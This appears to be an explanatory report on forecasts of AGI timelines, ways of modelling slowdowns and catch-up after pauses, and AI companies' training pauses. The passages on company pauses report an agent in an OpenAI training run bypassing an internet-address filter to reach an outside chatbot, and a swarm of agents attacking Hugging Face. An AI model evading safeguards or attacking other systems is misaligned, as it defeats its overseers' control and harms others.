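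The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will reach its Automated Coder milestone, the point at which AI could replace a leading AI company's programmers. Lee reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, forecast in April 2026 that this would happen in 2028. His colleague Brendan Halstead later gave a 60% chance of it happening by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035, assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

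| Forecaster | What AI must do | Forecast | When asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents | Every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% by 2042 | December 2024 |
| AI Impacts respondents | Every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% by 2098 | December 2024 |
| LEAP experts | Outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, within a cost limit | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 | April–May 2026 |
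| LEAP superforecasters | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 | April–May 2026 |
| LEAP experts | Succeed at 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more | 50% by 2030 | April–May 2026 |
| Metaculus | Pass the tests for "weakly general AI" | Median August 2028 | July 2026 |
| Metaculus | Pass the tests for the "first general AI system", including robotics | Median October 2032 | July 2026 |
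| Kokotajlo | Replace the programmers at a leading AI company | 2028 | April 2026 |
| Halstead | The same | 60% by January 2030 | Mid-2026 |
| Cybernews respondents | A wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person | 47% say it exists or will within two years | October 2026 |

The same LEAP experts gave dates for long software tasks and for AGI in the same weeks, and the two dates are 20 years apart. Metaculus's two dates are only about four years apart, even though the definition for the later one requires a robot. Averaging the numbers in the table would not give a date for human-level AI, because most of them refer to different events.

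### Forecasts by company leaders

Executives tend to give dates in interviews, without written rules for judging whether they were right. Amodei's forecasts are relatively specific, but his standard has changed a lot since 2023. By 2026 he was forecasting "a country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for millions of copies of a model that surpasses Nobel prizewinners in most fields. In an interview with Patel that year, he gave this a 90% chance within ten years. He was almost certain about work whose results can be verified, and expected AI to do software engineering from start to finish within one or two years. He had slightly more doubt about planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

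Amodei's two forecasts, for about 2026 and for 2036, use different standards and probabilities, so they don't show that his AGI date slipped by a decade. An hour's educated conversation is a far lower standard than a country of geniuses. In 2023 he said the conversational model "could" arrive in two or three years, whereas he gave the 2036 date 90% confidence, and most forecasters' 90% date falls many years after their median date.

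Amodei complained to Patel that people repeatedly misunderstood his predictions about programming in a similar way. In 2025 he predicted that AI would soon write 90% of the lines of code, and many people thought he meant that companies would need 90% fewer programmers. He listed the steps in between: AI writes all the code, then does 90% of the whole job, including testing and writing memos, and then does everything programmers do today. Even then, he said, programmers could move to higher-level work, and demand for them would fall by 90% only later.

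Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, moved his forecast for AGI earlier while using the same term. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that in December 2025 he thought AGI could be five to ten years away, or 2030 to 2035. By May 2026 he was saying around 2030, possibly sooner, and in an October interview he said 2028 or 2029. He described himself as "updating nearer and nearer", and was more confident partly because of progress with AI agents. He seems to have changed his mind about how fast AI is advancing, since the term stayed the same and only ten months passed. But without a fixed test for AGI, it's hard to rule out that his idea of it also changed somewhat.

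Hassabis has also acknowledged using urgent language partly to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. That is a reason to give more weight to forecasts with written criteria, though it doesn't mean his date is insincere.

Forecasts for a higher standard can have earlier dates than forecasts for a lower one. In October 2026 Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, said superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away, according to NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*. This is earlier than Hassabis's date for AGI, which is supposed to be the lower standard. Turner said models were already superintelligent in many ways at mathematics, but he was most concerned with persuasion, strategic thinking and cybersecurity. A system might become dangerously good at these while still failing at much of what an educated adult can do.

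The *State of AI Report 2026*, published on 8 October by Nathan Benaich of the investment firm Air Street Capital, gives no definition at all. The last of its nine predictions for the next 12 months reads only "AGI 2027". The report grades its predictions a year later. Lee notes that it judged two of the previous year's ten to be right, five partly right and three wrong, and that it counts a prediction with several conditions only if all of them are met.

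Benaich's prediction, "AGI 2027", doesn't specify what would count as AGI. Under the Cybernews definition, more than a fifth of the researchers polled would say AGI arrived before 2027. Under the LEAP definition, Benaich would have to show that a system outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that claim could be false even after a year of remarkable progress. In October 2027 he could choose either definition, and his choice would determine whether the prediction was graded correct. As an investor, he also has an interest in the outcome. He could have avoided the problem by naming the test and the judges when he made the prediction.

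### Disagreement about speed

When forecasters use the same definition, the gaps between their dates show how much they disagree about the pace of AI itself. LEAP's experts and superforecasters, using the same definition of AGI, are only three years apart, at 2050 and 2047. Asked when AI would succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. These answers span nine years even though the question was fairly precise, but many members of the public probably knew little about the test.

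Individual forecasts can differ widely even when groups differ little. In the 2023 survey, 46% of those who answered a question on this thought they disagreed "a moderate amount" with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would exist, and 10% "a lot". Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the others.

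Where people work may matter more. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked American adults and Anthropic staff whether AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Among the public, 39% said yes, compared with 91% of the staff. Over half of the staff also said AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. This second comparison is less informative because respondents were judging their own jobs, and an Anthropic programmer's work is very different from a nurse's.

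Anthropic's staff see new models before the public does, which may make their forecasts better. They also chose to work at a company whose success depends on rapid progress, and many of them stand to gain financially from it. The survey can't separate these explanations. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) found a similar divide among 25 leading researchers interviewed in August and September 2025. The researchers agreed that AI could in principle improve itself repeatedly, but disagreed about when, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at frontier companies.

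Two of the forecasts in the table also suggest real disagreement, even though their definitions differ. High-level machine intelligence covers every task, including physical ones, and must be cheaper than human workers. LEAP's version of AGI excludes physical work, allows AI to fail at a tenth of each occupation's tasks, and lets it cost five times as much as a person. LEAP's standard is much easier in those respects, yet its date is later, at 2050 instead of 2042. Its respondents also answered more than a year after the others. LEAP does set a higher bar for the human comparison, and it requires a commercial product. On balance, though, its definition seems likely to make the date earlier, so the remaining explanations for the gap are differences in wording, in the method of combining answers, and in the forecasters' own views.

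Forecasts also change over time when the definition stays the same. The AI Impacts date for high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. 80,000 Hours describes a 2022 study in which 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance that AGI, as Metaculus defines it, would arrive by 2048. In July 2026 Metaculus's forecasters gave the same event a 50% chance by October 2032. Some of that difference comes from four years of progress and some from who was forecasting, since Metaculus tends to attract people who are unusually interested in AI.

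Dates can also move in both directions. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario from April 2025, had AI automate its own development in 2027. In December 2025 the project revised its dates, and Kokotajlo said his prediction was now "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. About three months later he put Automated Coder in 2028. It isn't clear which milestone he had in mind in December, so part of the move from 2030 to 2028 may again come from a different definition.

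He also said in December that his dates were already later than 2027 when the scenario came out. The scenario used the mode, the most likely year, which usually comes before the median when a forecaster thinks long delays are possible. Someone might consider 2027 the most likely year and still think the event has less than a 50% chance of happening by the end of that year.

### How earlier forecasts have turned out

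Nobody can yet check a forecast of AGI in 2050, but it is now possible to check many shorter forecasts by the same groups. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with about 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

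In posts from September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) gave an earlier example from its 2022 forecasting tournament. AI achieved a gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the tournament's superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and its experts 8.6%. One such miss proves little, because the tournament produced forecasts on 172 questions, and a well-calibrated forecaster who gives many different events a 2% chance should see a few of them happen. The later results are stronger evidence because nearly all the errors are in the same direction.

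| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | LEAP experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
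| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving a famous open maths problem | AI Impacts respondents: about 2054 | OpenAI claimed one in September 2026, not yet validated |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most, so the typical forecaster did worse. In December 2024, the AI Impacts respondents gave a date for the maths problem that was nearly three decades too late, if the claimed solution holds up.

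Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he wasn't sure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. If steady progress doubles a low score each period, a score of 2% rises to 4%, then 8%, then 16%. Someone who sees the rise from 2% to 4% and expects another two points each period would forecast 8% instead of 16%.

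Forecasters have underestimated AI less consistently outside benchmarks and company revenue. Todd and most other forecasters expected little visible effect on GDP or employment by now, and he says they were right. His median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for frontier AI companies by the end of 2026 was probably too optimistic. Forecasters have most underestimated progress on tests that a computer can score, where reinforcement learning works best. Those errors are good evidence that forecasters expect progress on such tests too late, but weaker evidence about when AI will outperform strong professionals in every office job.

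Todd has a stake in the result. He sits on the LEAP panel, graded his own forecasts, and wrote an article in March 2025 arguing that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. Many critics said it repeated company hype, and his conclusion vindicates it. However, he also reports his failures, including giving the famous maths problem a 7% chance of being solved by the end of 2027, and most of the benchmark results are public.

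The Forecasting Research Institute has less reason to exaggerate its panel's mistakes, since its work depends on people valuing the panel's forecasts. In a 2026 report on the future of AI research, it still said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The time-horizon forecast was a mild underestimate. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026, and METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. The experts had expected roughly that much progress to take until the end of the year.

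The AI Futures Project compared how far each measure in *AI 2027* had moved with the change predicted in the scenario. It found that events had moved at about 70–90% of the predicted pace, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them, which is a good result for a scenario many people thought extreme. Revenue grew faster than predicted. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at around $65 billion.

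But the project's forecasters graded their own scenario, using measures they chose. They dropped some older predictions from the comparison, and they admit that the scenario was wrong about how the Chinese government would organise its AI companies and how much public attention AI would get. A fairly small difference in pace also changes the forecast date. They calculate that Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%.

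Todd's rule of thumb for company leaders' forecasts is that what they said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months. If the same factor of one to three applied to Hassabis's latest forecast of two to three years, AGI would arrive between late 2028 and late 2035. But there is no evidence that the factor holds over periods that long or for events without a definition.

In the 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei said the technology had advanced roughly as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there", from the level of a smart high-school student to a smart college student and then to the beginnings of doctoral and professional work. He admitted that he might not have predicted how far ahead programming would get. He has an obvious interest in this account because he heads a company that needs investors to believe in continued progress, but it fits the general direction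 of the benchmark results.

His margin of error is very wide compared with his 2023 forecast. An error of one year in either direction would stretch the window for an educated conversationalist from August 2024 to August 2027, and an error of two years would stretch it from August 2023, when he made the forecast, to August 2028. However, he was describing the overall trend, not assessing that particular prediction.

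## What do forecasts assume about slowdowns, and how is a delay calculated?

Amodei's margin of a year or two applies only to the technology. His 2023 forecast left out any decision to slow development, so before comparing it with other forecasts, we need to know whether they left out such decisions too.

The AI Futures Project forecasts what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible and no government steps in, because it thinks this is more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are. It settled on this approach only in mid-2026. Until then, its background notes implied that its dates allowed for slowdowns, while some of its forecasters were leaving them out. So it is unclear whether Kokotajlo was allowing for slowdowns in April 2026, when he forecast Automated Coder for 2028.

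The Forecasting Research Institute didn't ask LEAP's panelists to assume that AI development would continue at full speed, so someone who expected a ten-year moratorium should have given a later year. But a ban that lasted until 2100 would lower the panel's 80% chance of AGI without changing its conditional date of 2050.

Forecasters on Metaculus also give a date without any condition. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, the question about weakly general AI, uses the date when someone first describes the system in public. If a company built such a system and kept it secret for a year, the answer would be a year later even though the technology wasn't delayed. In August 2025, the middle half of the forecast distribution for the harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), ran from November 2027 to December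 2041. That range is wide enough to allow for slowdowns, but forecasters aren't asked how likely they think a slowdown is, so nobody can calculate the date they would expect without one.

The AI Impacts survey excludes some slowdowns but not necessarily all, because Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume no major disruption to science when they asked about high-level machine intelligence. A world war would presumably count as a disruption. Researchers might disagree about whether a law limiting the size of training runs is a disruption to science or ordinary regulation.

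### Adding the chance of a slowdown

Suppose two forecasters agree about everything. They think that at full speed, AI has a 15% chance of reaching some standard by the end of year one, 35% by year two, 50% by year three, 60% by year four and 70% by year five. They also think there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would add three years. One of them publishes a full-speed forecast, with a median of three years. The other includes the slowdown, using this formula:

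P(by t) = 0.7F(t) + 0.3F(t − 3)

F(t) is the full-speed chance of arrival by year t, and it is zero before the starting date. There is a 70% chance that the full-speed forecast applies unchanged and a 30% chance that arrival comes three years later than it would at full speed. With F(4) = 60% and F(1) = 15%, the overall chance of arrival by year four is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 15%, or 46.5%.

| By the end of | At full speed | Including the possible slowdown |
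|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 15% | 10.5% |
| Year 2 | 35% | 24.5% |
| Year 3 | 50% | 35% |
| Year 4 | 60% | 46.5% |
| Year 5 | 70% | 59.5% |

If the chance rises evenly during year five, it passes 50% after about 4.3 years. The two forecasters' dates differ by 1.3 years even though the forecasters don't disagree.

The median moves by 1.3 years even though the average delay is only 0.9 years (30% of three years). By year three, the possible slowdown has lowered the forecast by 15 percentage points. After that, the full-speed chance grows by only ten points a year, so recovering those 15 points takes more than a year.

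The median is much less sensitive to how long a severe slowdown lasts. If the forecasters feared a permanent ban instead of a three-year slowdown, the overall chance would still reach 49% by year five, and the median would probably come soon after. The median alone may therefore not show a substantial chance that the event never happens.

The 30% chance of a slowdown and the three years it adds are guesses, and so are the full-speed figures, which are a judgement about technology. If the chance of the same slowdown were 10%, the median would be about 3.5 years, and at 50% it would be 4.8. If the chance stayed at 30% but the slowdown added only one year, the median would be 3.4.

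The formula also assumes that a slowdown would delay AI by three years no matter when AI would otherwise have arrived, even if that was within months. But a government can't delay something that has already happened, so if no slowdown could begin before the end of year two, the median would be about 3.6 years. On the other hand, governments may be more likely to act when progress is fast and alarming. In this example, that would push the median beyond 4.3 years, because the slowdowns would mostly affect the cases in which AI was about to arrive.

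In 2023, Metaculus made an early attempt to put numbers on such conditions at a two-day workshop with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose open letter had just called for a six-month pause in leading AI development. About 20 forecasters and specialists estimated how likely certain policies were if some event happened first, and how likely certain AI developments were with and without a policy.

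One question was about whether language models would improve the software that lets them act as agents. Participants gave this a 90% chance if governments didn't restrict programs' access to the models, and a 67% chance if they did. They gave such a restriction only a 7% chance of existing by 2027, so the overall chance is 0.93 × 90% + 0.07 × 67%, or about 88%. Participants thought the restriction would make a large difference, but it hardly changes the overall forecast because they thought it so unlikely.

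The restriction alone may not explain the gap between 90% and 67%, because a government that had passed one would probably also have taken other steps against self-improving AI. The self-improvement forecast also had no deadline, so a delay can't be calculated from it.

Participants estimated a 10% chance that the United States would limit computing power by 2025, or 30% if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first. To count as "moderate", a catastrophe only had to lead a head of state or senior minister from one of five major powers to express concern publicly. The higher figure supports the suspicion that slowdowns depend on how AI is going. On average, five or six people answered each question, and Metaculus warned that the forecasts had "low to moderate resilience", meaning they could easily change.

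### From a restriction to a delay

To replace the invented three years with an estimate, a forecaster must first identify what a restriction would take away from developers. Developers need computing power to train models and run experiments, people to design the experiments and, increasingly, AI to help those people. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sorts restrictions partly by what they limit. A government could restrict the share of computing power that companies use for research, the supply of chips, the use of AI in research, the researchers themselves, or the release of models to the public.

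Restricting the release of models may not slow research at all if developers learn mainly from training them, as AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out. Developers would lose some revenue, which might matter after a year or two but probably not after a month.

A restriction causes a long delay only if it cuts something that limits progress. Suppose a government bans the use of AI in AI research for a year. If AI had been making research 10% faster, the ban delays progress by about a month. If AI had been doubling the pace, the delay is six months. If METR's assessment of Anthropic in October 2026 is right, such a ban would probably have delayed that company by several months by then.

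Some AI development usually continues during a slowdown. The AI Futures Project considers a rule that would make companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers. This would stop them from training frontier models, but their engineers could still find cheaper ways to run existing ones. Companies could also generate training data before the rule took effect and save it for later.

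After a restriction ends, a developer may make up some of the lost time. For a temporary restriction, a rough estimate is:

delay = length × share of progress stopped × (1 − share recovered)

Suppose a ban on large training runs lasts six months. Work on algorithms and data continues and provides 40% of the usual progress, so the ban delays progress by 60% of six months, or 3.6 months. If developers later make up a third of that lost time, the final delay is 2.4 months, less than half the length of the ban.

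This formula doesn't work for a restriction that permanently lowers the rate of progress, because the delay then grows with the amount of progress a standard requires. If METR's 50% time horizon doubles every four months, it takes about 14 months to go from 16 hours to a working month, and about 28 months to go from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours. A three-month pause adds at most three months to either period. Permanently halving the rate adds about 14 months to the first and about 28 months to the second.

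### If computing power grows more slowly

Progress can also slow without a deliberate decision, because companies run short of money or chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much such shortages would delay longer time horizons. The same calculation could apply to a law that limited the growth of computing power.

In their model, a model's time horizon depends on effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, and experiments also need computing power. The paper derives three relations between growth rates:

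growth in horizon = γ × (growth in training compute + growth in algorithms)

growth in algorithms = (λ/β) × growth in experimental compute

growth in horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth in total research compute

γ is the percentage by which the time horizon grows when effective compute grows by 1%. The ratio λ/β measures how much algorithms improve as experiments expand, after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. The last line combines the other two, assuming that training and experiments keep constant shares of total research compute. If γ and λ/β stay constant, halving the growth of computing power halves the growth of the time horizon.

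To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use essentially the same algorithms, so differences in their horizons should come from computing power. They estimate γ at about 0.45, which means that ten times the training compute nearly triples the horizon. A single value of γ fitted the data fairly well across a roughly 10,000-fold range of computing power, but the gains seemed to level off for the largest models. The paper calls the evidence limited. It covers only two families, and the researchers estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks instead of measuring them.

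For their forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its spending on computing power up to 2030, as reported by The Information. In these projections, computing power grows at about its historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. They assume that after 2030 it keeps growing at the 2029–2030 rate. As a result, a 50% horizon of one month arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. An 80% horizon of one month arrives seven years later than on the trend. The delay is longer at 80% because the 80% horizon starts out shorter, so more of the growth it needs falls in the slow period.

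Two appendices use different assumptions. If progress in algorithms also depends on the number of researchers, and companies keep hiring at the same rate, halving the growth of computing power lowers horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. If returns to computing power diminish, and there are some hints of this in the data, the delays become much longer. For example, a 50% horizon of one week would arrive seven years late instead of two.

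The model's most questionable assumption is that computing power limits research and that more research labour, human or AI, would not make up for a shortage of it. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves AI software ever faster on much the same hardware. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this, and say the model holds only until such a process begins, if it ever does. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which Becker also co-wrote, predicts that limits on computing power would slow the growth of horizons only somewhat, because companies would invest more in algorithms. It also predicts that AI will automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reach tens of hours, which would shorten the wait for a one-month horizon. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours by March 2026, so that point may be near.

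The dates also assume a doubling time of about seven months, while METR's January 2026 release found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. If the faster trend lasts, models could reach a one-month horizon in 2027, before the growth in OpenAI's computing power is due to slow down, so the slowdown wouldn't delay that milestone at all. The faster trend is also a problem for the model's proof of proportionality, which assumes that horizons have grown at a constant rate. The result still seems useful as a warning that lasting limits on computing power could cause delays of years at the more demanding standards, but the particular dates deserve much less trust.

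### Catching up after a pause

Suppose a government bans large training runs for a year while factories keep making chips and researchers keep having ideas. When the ban ends, developers can use the new chips and ideas all at once. This backlog is often called an overhang, and it could undo part of the delay.

*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that capabilities could jump almost overnight when a pause ends, and that the jump would be larger the longer the pause had lasted. Governments that saw this coming might be afraid to lift the pause and so keep extending it. An overhang could therefore shorten the delay after a pause ends but also prolong the pause itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists an overhang among the ways a pause could backfire, because sudden advances would be riskier than steady ones and society would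 have had no chance to get used to weaker systems.

AI Impacts describes two simplified models of what might happen after a pause. With full catch-up, there is an underlying curve of progress, and developers return to it as soon as they are allowed to. With no catch-up, they resume at the old rate from where they stopped. For example, a one-year pause might begin six months before one milestone is due and two years before another. With full catch-up, anything due during the pause arrives when it ends, so the first milestone is six months late and the second is on time. With no catch-up, both are a year late.

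AI Impacts expects the truth to lie somewhere between these models but doesn't know where. It suggests asking how much weaker than GPT-4 the result would have been if someone had done an equally large training run in 2018. If it would have been almost as good, hardware matters most, and a developer with enough chips could catch up quickly. If it would have been much worse, developers must have learned a lot since 2018 that a rival couldn't make up for with chips alone.

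AI capabilities may not fully catch up after a pause, partly because developers learn from each training run. A very large run goes better if the company did one a tenth of the size a year earlier. AI progress also helps drive further progress by bringing in revenue, investors, talented staff and useful data, and a pause interrupts all of these. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* similarly argues that capabilities depend on algorithms and supporting infrastructure as well as hardware, so we shouldn't expect them to return quickly and fully to their old path. It adds that a pause clearly gains time if AI would otherwise have arrived before the pause ended.

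The equations of Whitfill and colleagues, by contrast, imply that AI progress would catch up after a pause if companies kept buying chips throughout it. Training compute would return to its old path as soon as the pause ended. Algorithms would follow within months, because experimentation grows so quickly that a missed year soon becomes a small part of the total. But the equations leave out lost revenue and treat lessons from earlier training runs like any other algorithmic progress, so they give a reason to expect substantial catch-up, but not necessarily full catch-up.

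Historical cases offer little help. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked at technologies that depend on one very important input, as AI depends on chips. Overhang was uncommon, according to the version posted on LessWrong. Land speed records were a partial case, but the fast growth did not last, and few people put much effort into breaking the records. The US navy showed something similar between the world wars, though apparently for different reasons, and other great powers' navies did not. One commenter questioned what such cases can show, since the relevant comparison is a technology whose development stopped and later resumed.

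The type of restriction also matters. If a tax makes chips more expensive, companies buy fewer, so less hardware is unused when the tax ends. If a limit on training runs rises gradually, developers can put their new chips to use as it rises. AI Impacts thinks an overhang matters mainly if a limit ends suddenly or companies find a way around it.

After a short pause, a company also seems less likely to catch up using stored hardware than it would after a long one. It can't save the computing time it loses while its chips sit idle. It can accumulate new chips and ideas, but it won't gain many of either in six weeks. Its researchers may still recover some of the time if they spend those weeks planning the next training run.

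### When a rival keeps going

Most forecasts of AGI are estimates of when the first developer will reach it. If the leading developer pauses and its rivals continue as before, that date is delayed by the length of the pause or by the leader's lead over its closest rival, whichever is shorter.

Suppose the leader pauses for six weeks. If its lead is four weeks, the closest rival reaches the standard first, four weeks after the leader would have, and the leader follows two weeks later. The pause therefore delays the date when any AI first reaches the standard by only four weeks. If the lead is three months, the leader still gets there first, six weeks late and about seven weeks ahead of the rival.

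A pause by a company that isn't leading doesn't delay the date when AI first reaches the standard. Bostrom wrote in 2026 that it was unclear which company was leading, and that any lead was a few months. If a company has a 50% chance of being three months ahead and a 50% chance of being behind, the expected delay from a six-week pause is three weeks.

The rule assumes that the pause doesn't change the rivals' speed. They might speed up by hiring the leader's researchers who don't want to wait or by winning its customers, or slow down if they had been copying the leader. If developers that fall behind can catch up quickly, a leader that resumes before anyone reaches the standard could regain much of its lost lead, so the delay would be shorter than the rule gives.

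Bostrom points out that a rival may also agree to stop if the case for caution is clear enough. The delay is then limited to the lead over the closest developer that keeps going. If every American company stopped, that developer would probably be Chinese. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up, because much of its progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. On that estimate, a halt by the United States alone could delay the date when AI first reaches the standard anywhere in the world by about a year at most, however long the halt lasted.

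## How much time have companies' pauses and withheld releases bought?

In 2023 Amodei treated a decision to slow down as something that might upset his forecast, but in September 2026 he called on developers to improve their models more slowly, though not to halt training (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI was speeding up AI research and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face in July. He hoped slower progress might allow "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability. He also thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because that year's models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks.

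Most of the delays companies have announced so far are measured in weeks. How much they change a forecast depends on when in development they occurred.

### Pretraining

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the earliest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He repeated that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", but said companies had to slow down enough to navigate safely. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that he said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

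Anthropic had told investors about the delay first, in its share prospectus filed on 26 October. It wrote that it had "recently" chosen to put off pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to make its weights harder to steal. The Tech Trenches blog post that points this out, *Same Song, New Ticker*, is highly critical of the company.

Anthropic used the time partly to move staff to safety and related work, according to Mynavi News, a Japanese outlet. In recent months it moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams responsible for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running models, and it is moving more than a hundred others. The outlet also reports that Anthropic now trains and runs its most sensitive models only on tightly restricted computers, and is revising its pretraining data and reinforcement learning tasks. Global News reports that staff found and fixed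 more than 18,000 security problems in internal systems.

Smaller-scale research has continued throughout. Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* reports that Amodei wrote in a note to the essay that this would recover part of the lost time, but far from all of it. He gave no figure, but if the smaller projects recovered a quarter of the six weeks, the lasting delay would be four and a half weeks, and if they recovered half, it would be three. The transfers could lengthen the delay, since people who used to train models may not return to that work in January.

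Even the full six-week delay makes only a small difference to capability. If time horizons double every four months, a company six weeks behind schedule has a horizon about a fifth shorter than it would otherwise have had, say 79 hours instead of 100. METR's measurements aren't precise enough to detect that difference. It also wouldn't appear immediately, because Anthropic can keep improving its existing models with reinforcement learning. The delay should mainly affect models that would have come out later in 2027.

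According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six to 12 months. This is a good argument that the delay hurts Anthropic's competitive position. It is also a reason to expect little effect on when the first company reaches a given standard, since one developer's pause can't move that date by more than that developer's lead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. The last, Gemini 4 Neon, came out on 18 November, about when Anthropic would have been starting its training run.

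### Reinforcement learning

OpenAI's pause in August affected a later stage. According to its September post *Path to Astra*, the company announced the pause on 18 August, stopped reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. The hold on that run therefore lasted at least ten days, and longer if it began before the announcement.

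A two-week pause in training delays a model's release by two weeks only if everything else has to wait for the training. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. If its security controls weren't ready until then, the pause didn't delay the release. If they were ready earlier, the model might have come out in the second half of August without the pause.

OpenAI stopped more of its work in September. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) dates the incident to 20 September. An agent in a training run had bypassed a filter on internet addresses and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI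 stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it was confident it had better safeguards.

OpenAI does not appear to have announced when the pause ended, so its length has to be inferred. An early December newsletter by Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model. If the pause lasted until then, it took about ten weeks, but it was probably much shorter. OpenAI's median researcher used 62% more coding agents by value in October than in September, which would be odd if the company's best agents were still switched off. Neither fact is conclusive, because the researchers may have been using older models and OpenAI may have finished most of the training for GPT-6.2 before the pause.

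### Use inside the company

Anthropic has also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, according to Global News. Calculating the effect of this delay would require knowing which model it was and how long the company waited. Amodei said setbacks in launching models internally and commercially had led to "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

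The other restriction on internal use lasts a fixed 14 days after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, Anthropic will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Research on safety, security and alignment (making models behave as intended) is exempt, provided Anthropic has established that the model is safe to use internally. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and says the period may get longer. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

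The rule doesn't stop research for two weeks, because Anthropic's researchers still have the previous model. They lose only the extra speed the new one would have given them:

time lost = 14 days × (1 − 1/a)

Here a is the pace of research with the new model divided by the pace with the old one. If the new model makes research 10% faster, the rule delays progress by a little over a day. If it makes research 30% faster, the delay is about three days, and if it doubles the pace, the delay is seven days. METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before compares two periods of a year or more, and the company trained several models in that time, so a single new model probably speeds up research by much less. If Anthropic trained four models a year and each made research 10–30% faster, the rule would delay it by 5 to 13 days a year.

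The waiting period might not delay anything. If researchers would have spent the first two weeks testing the new model anyway, it only commits them to their usual practice.

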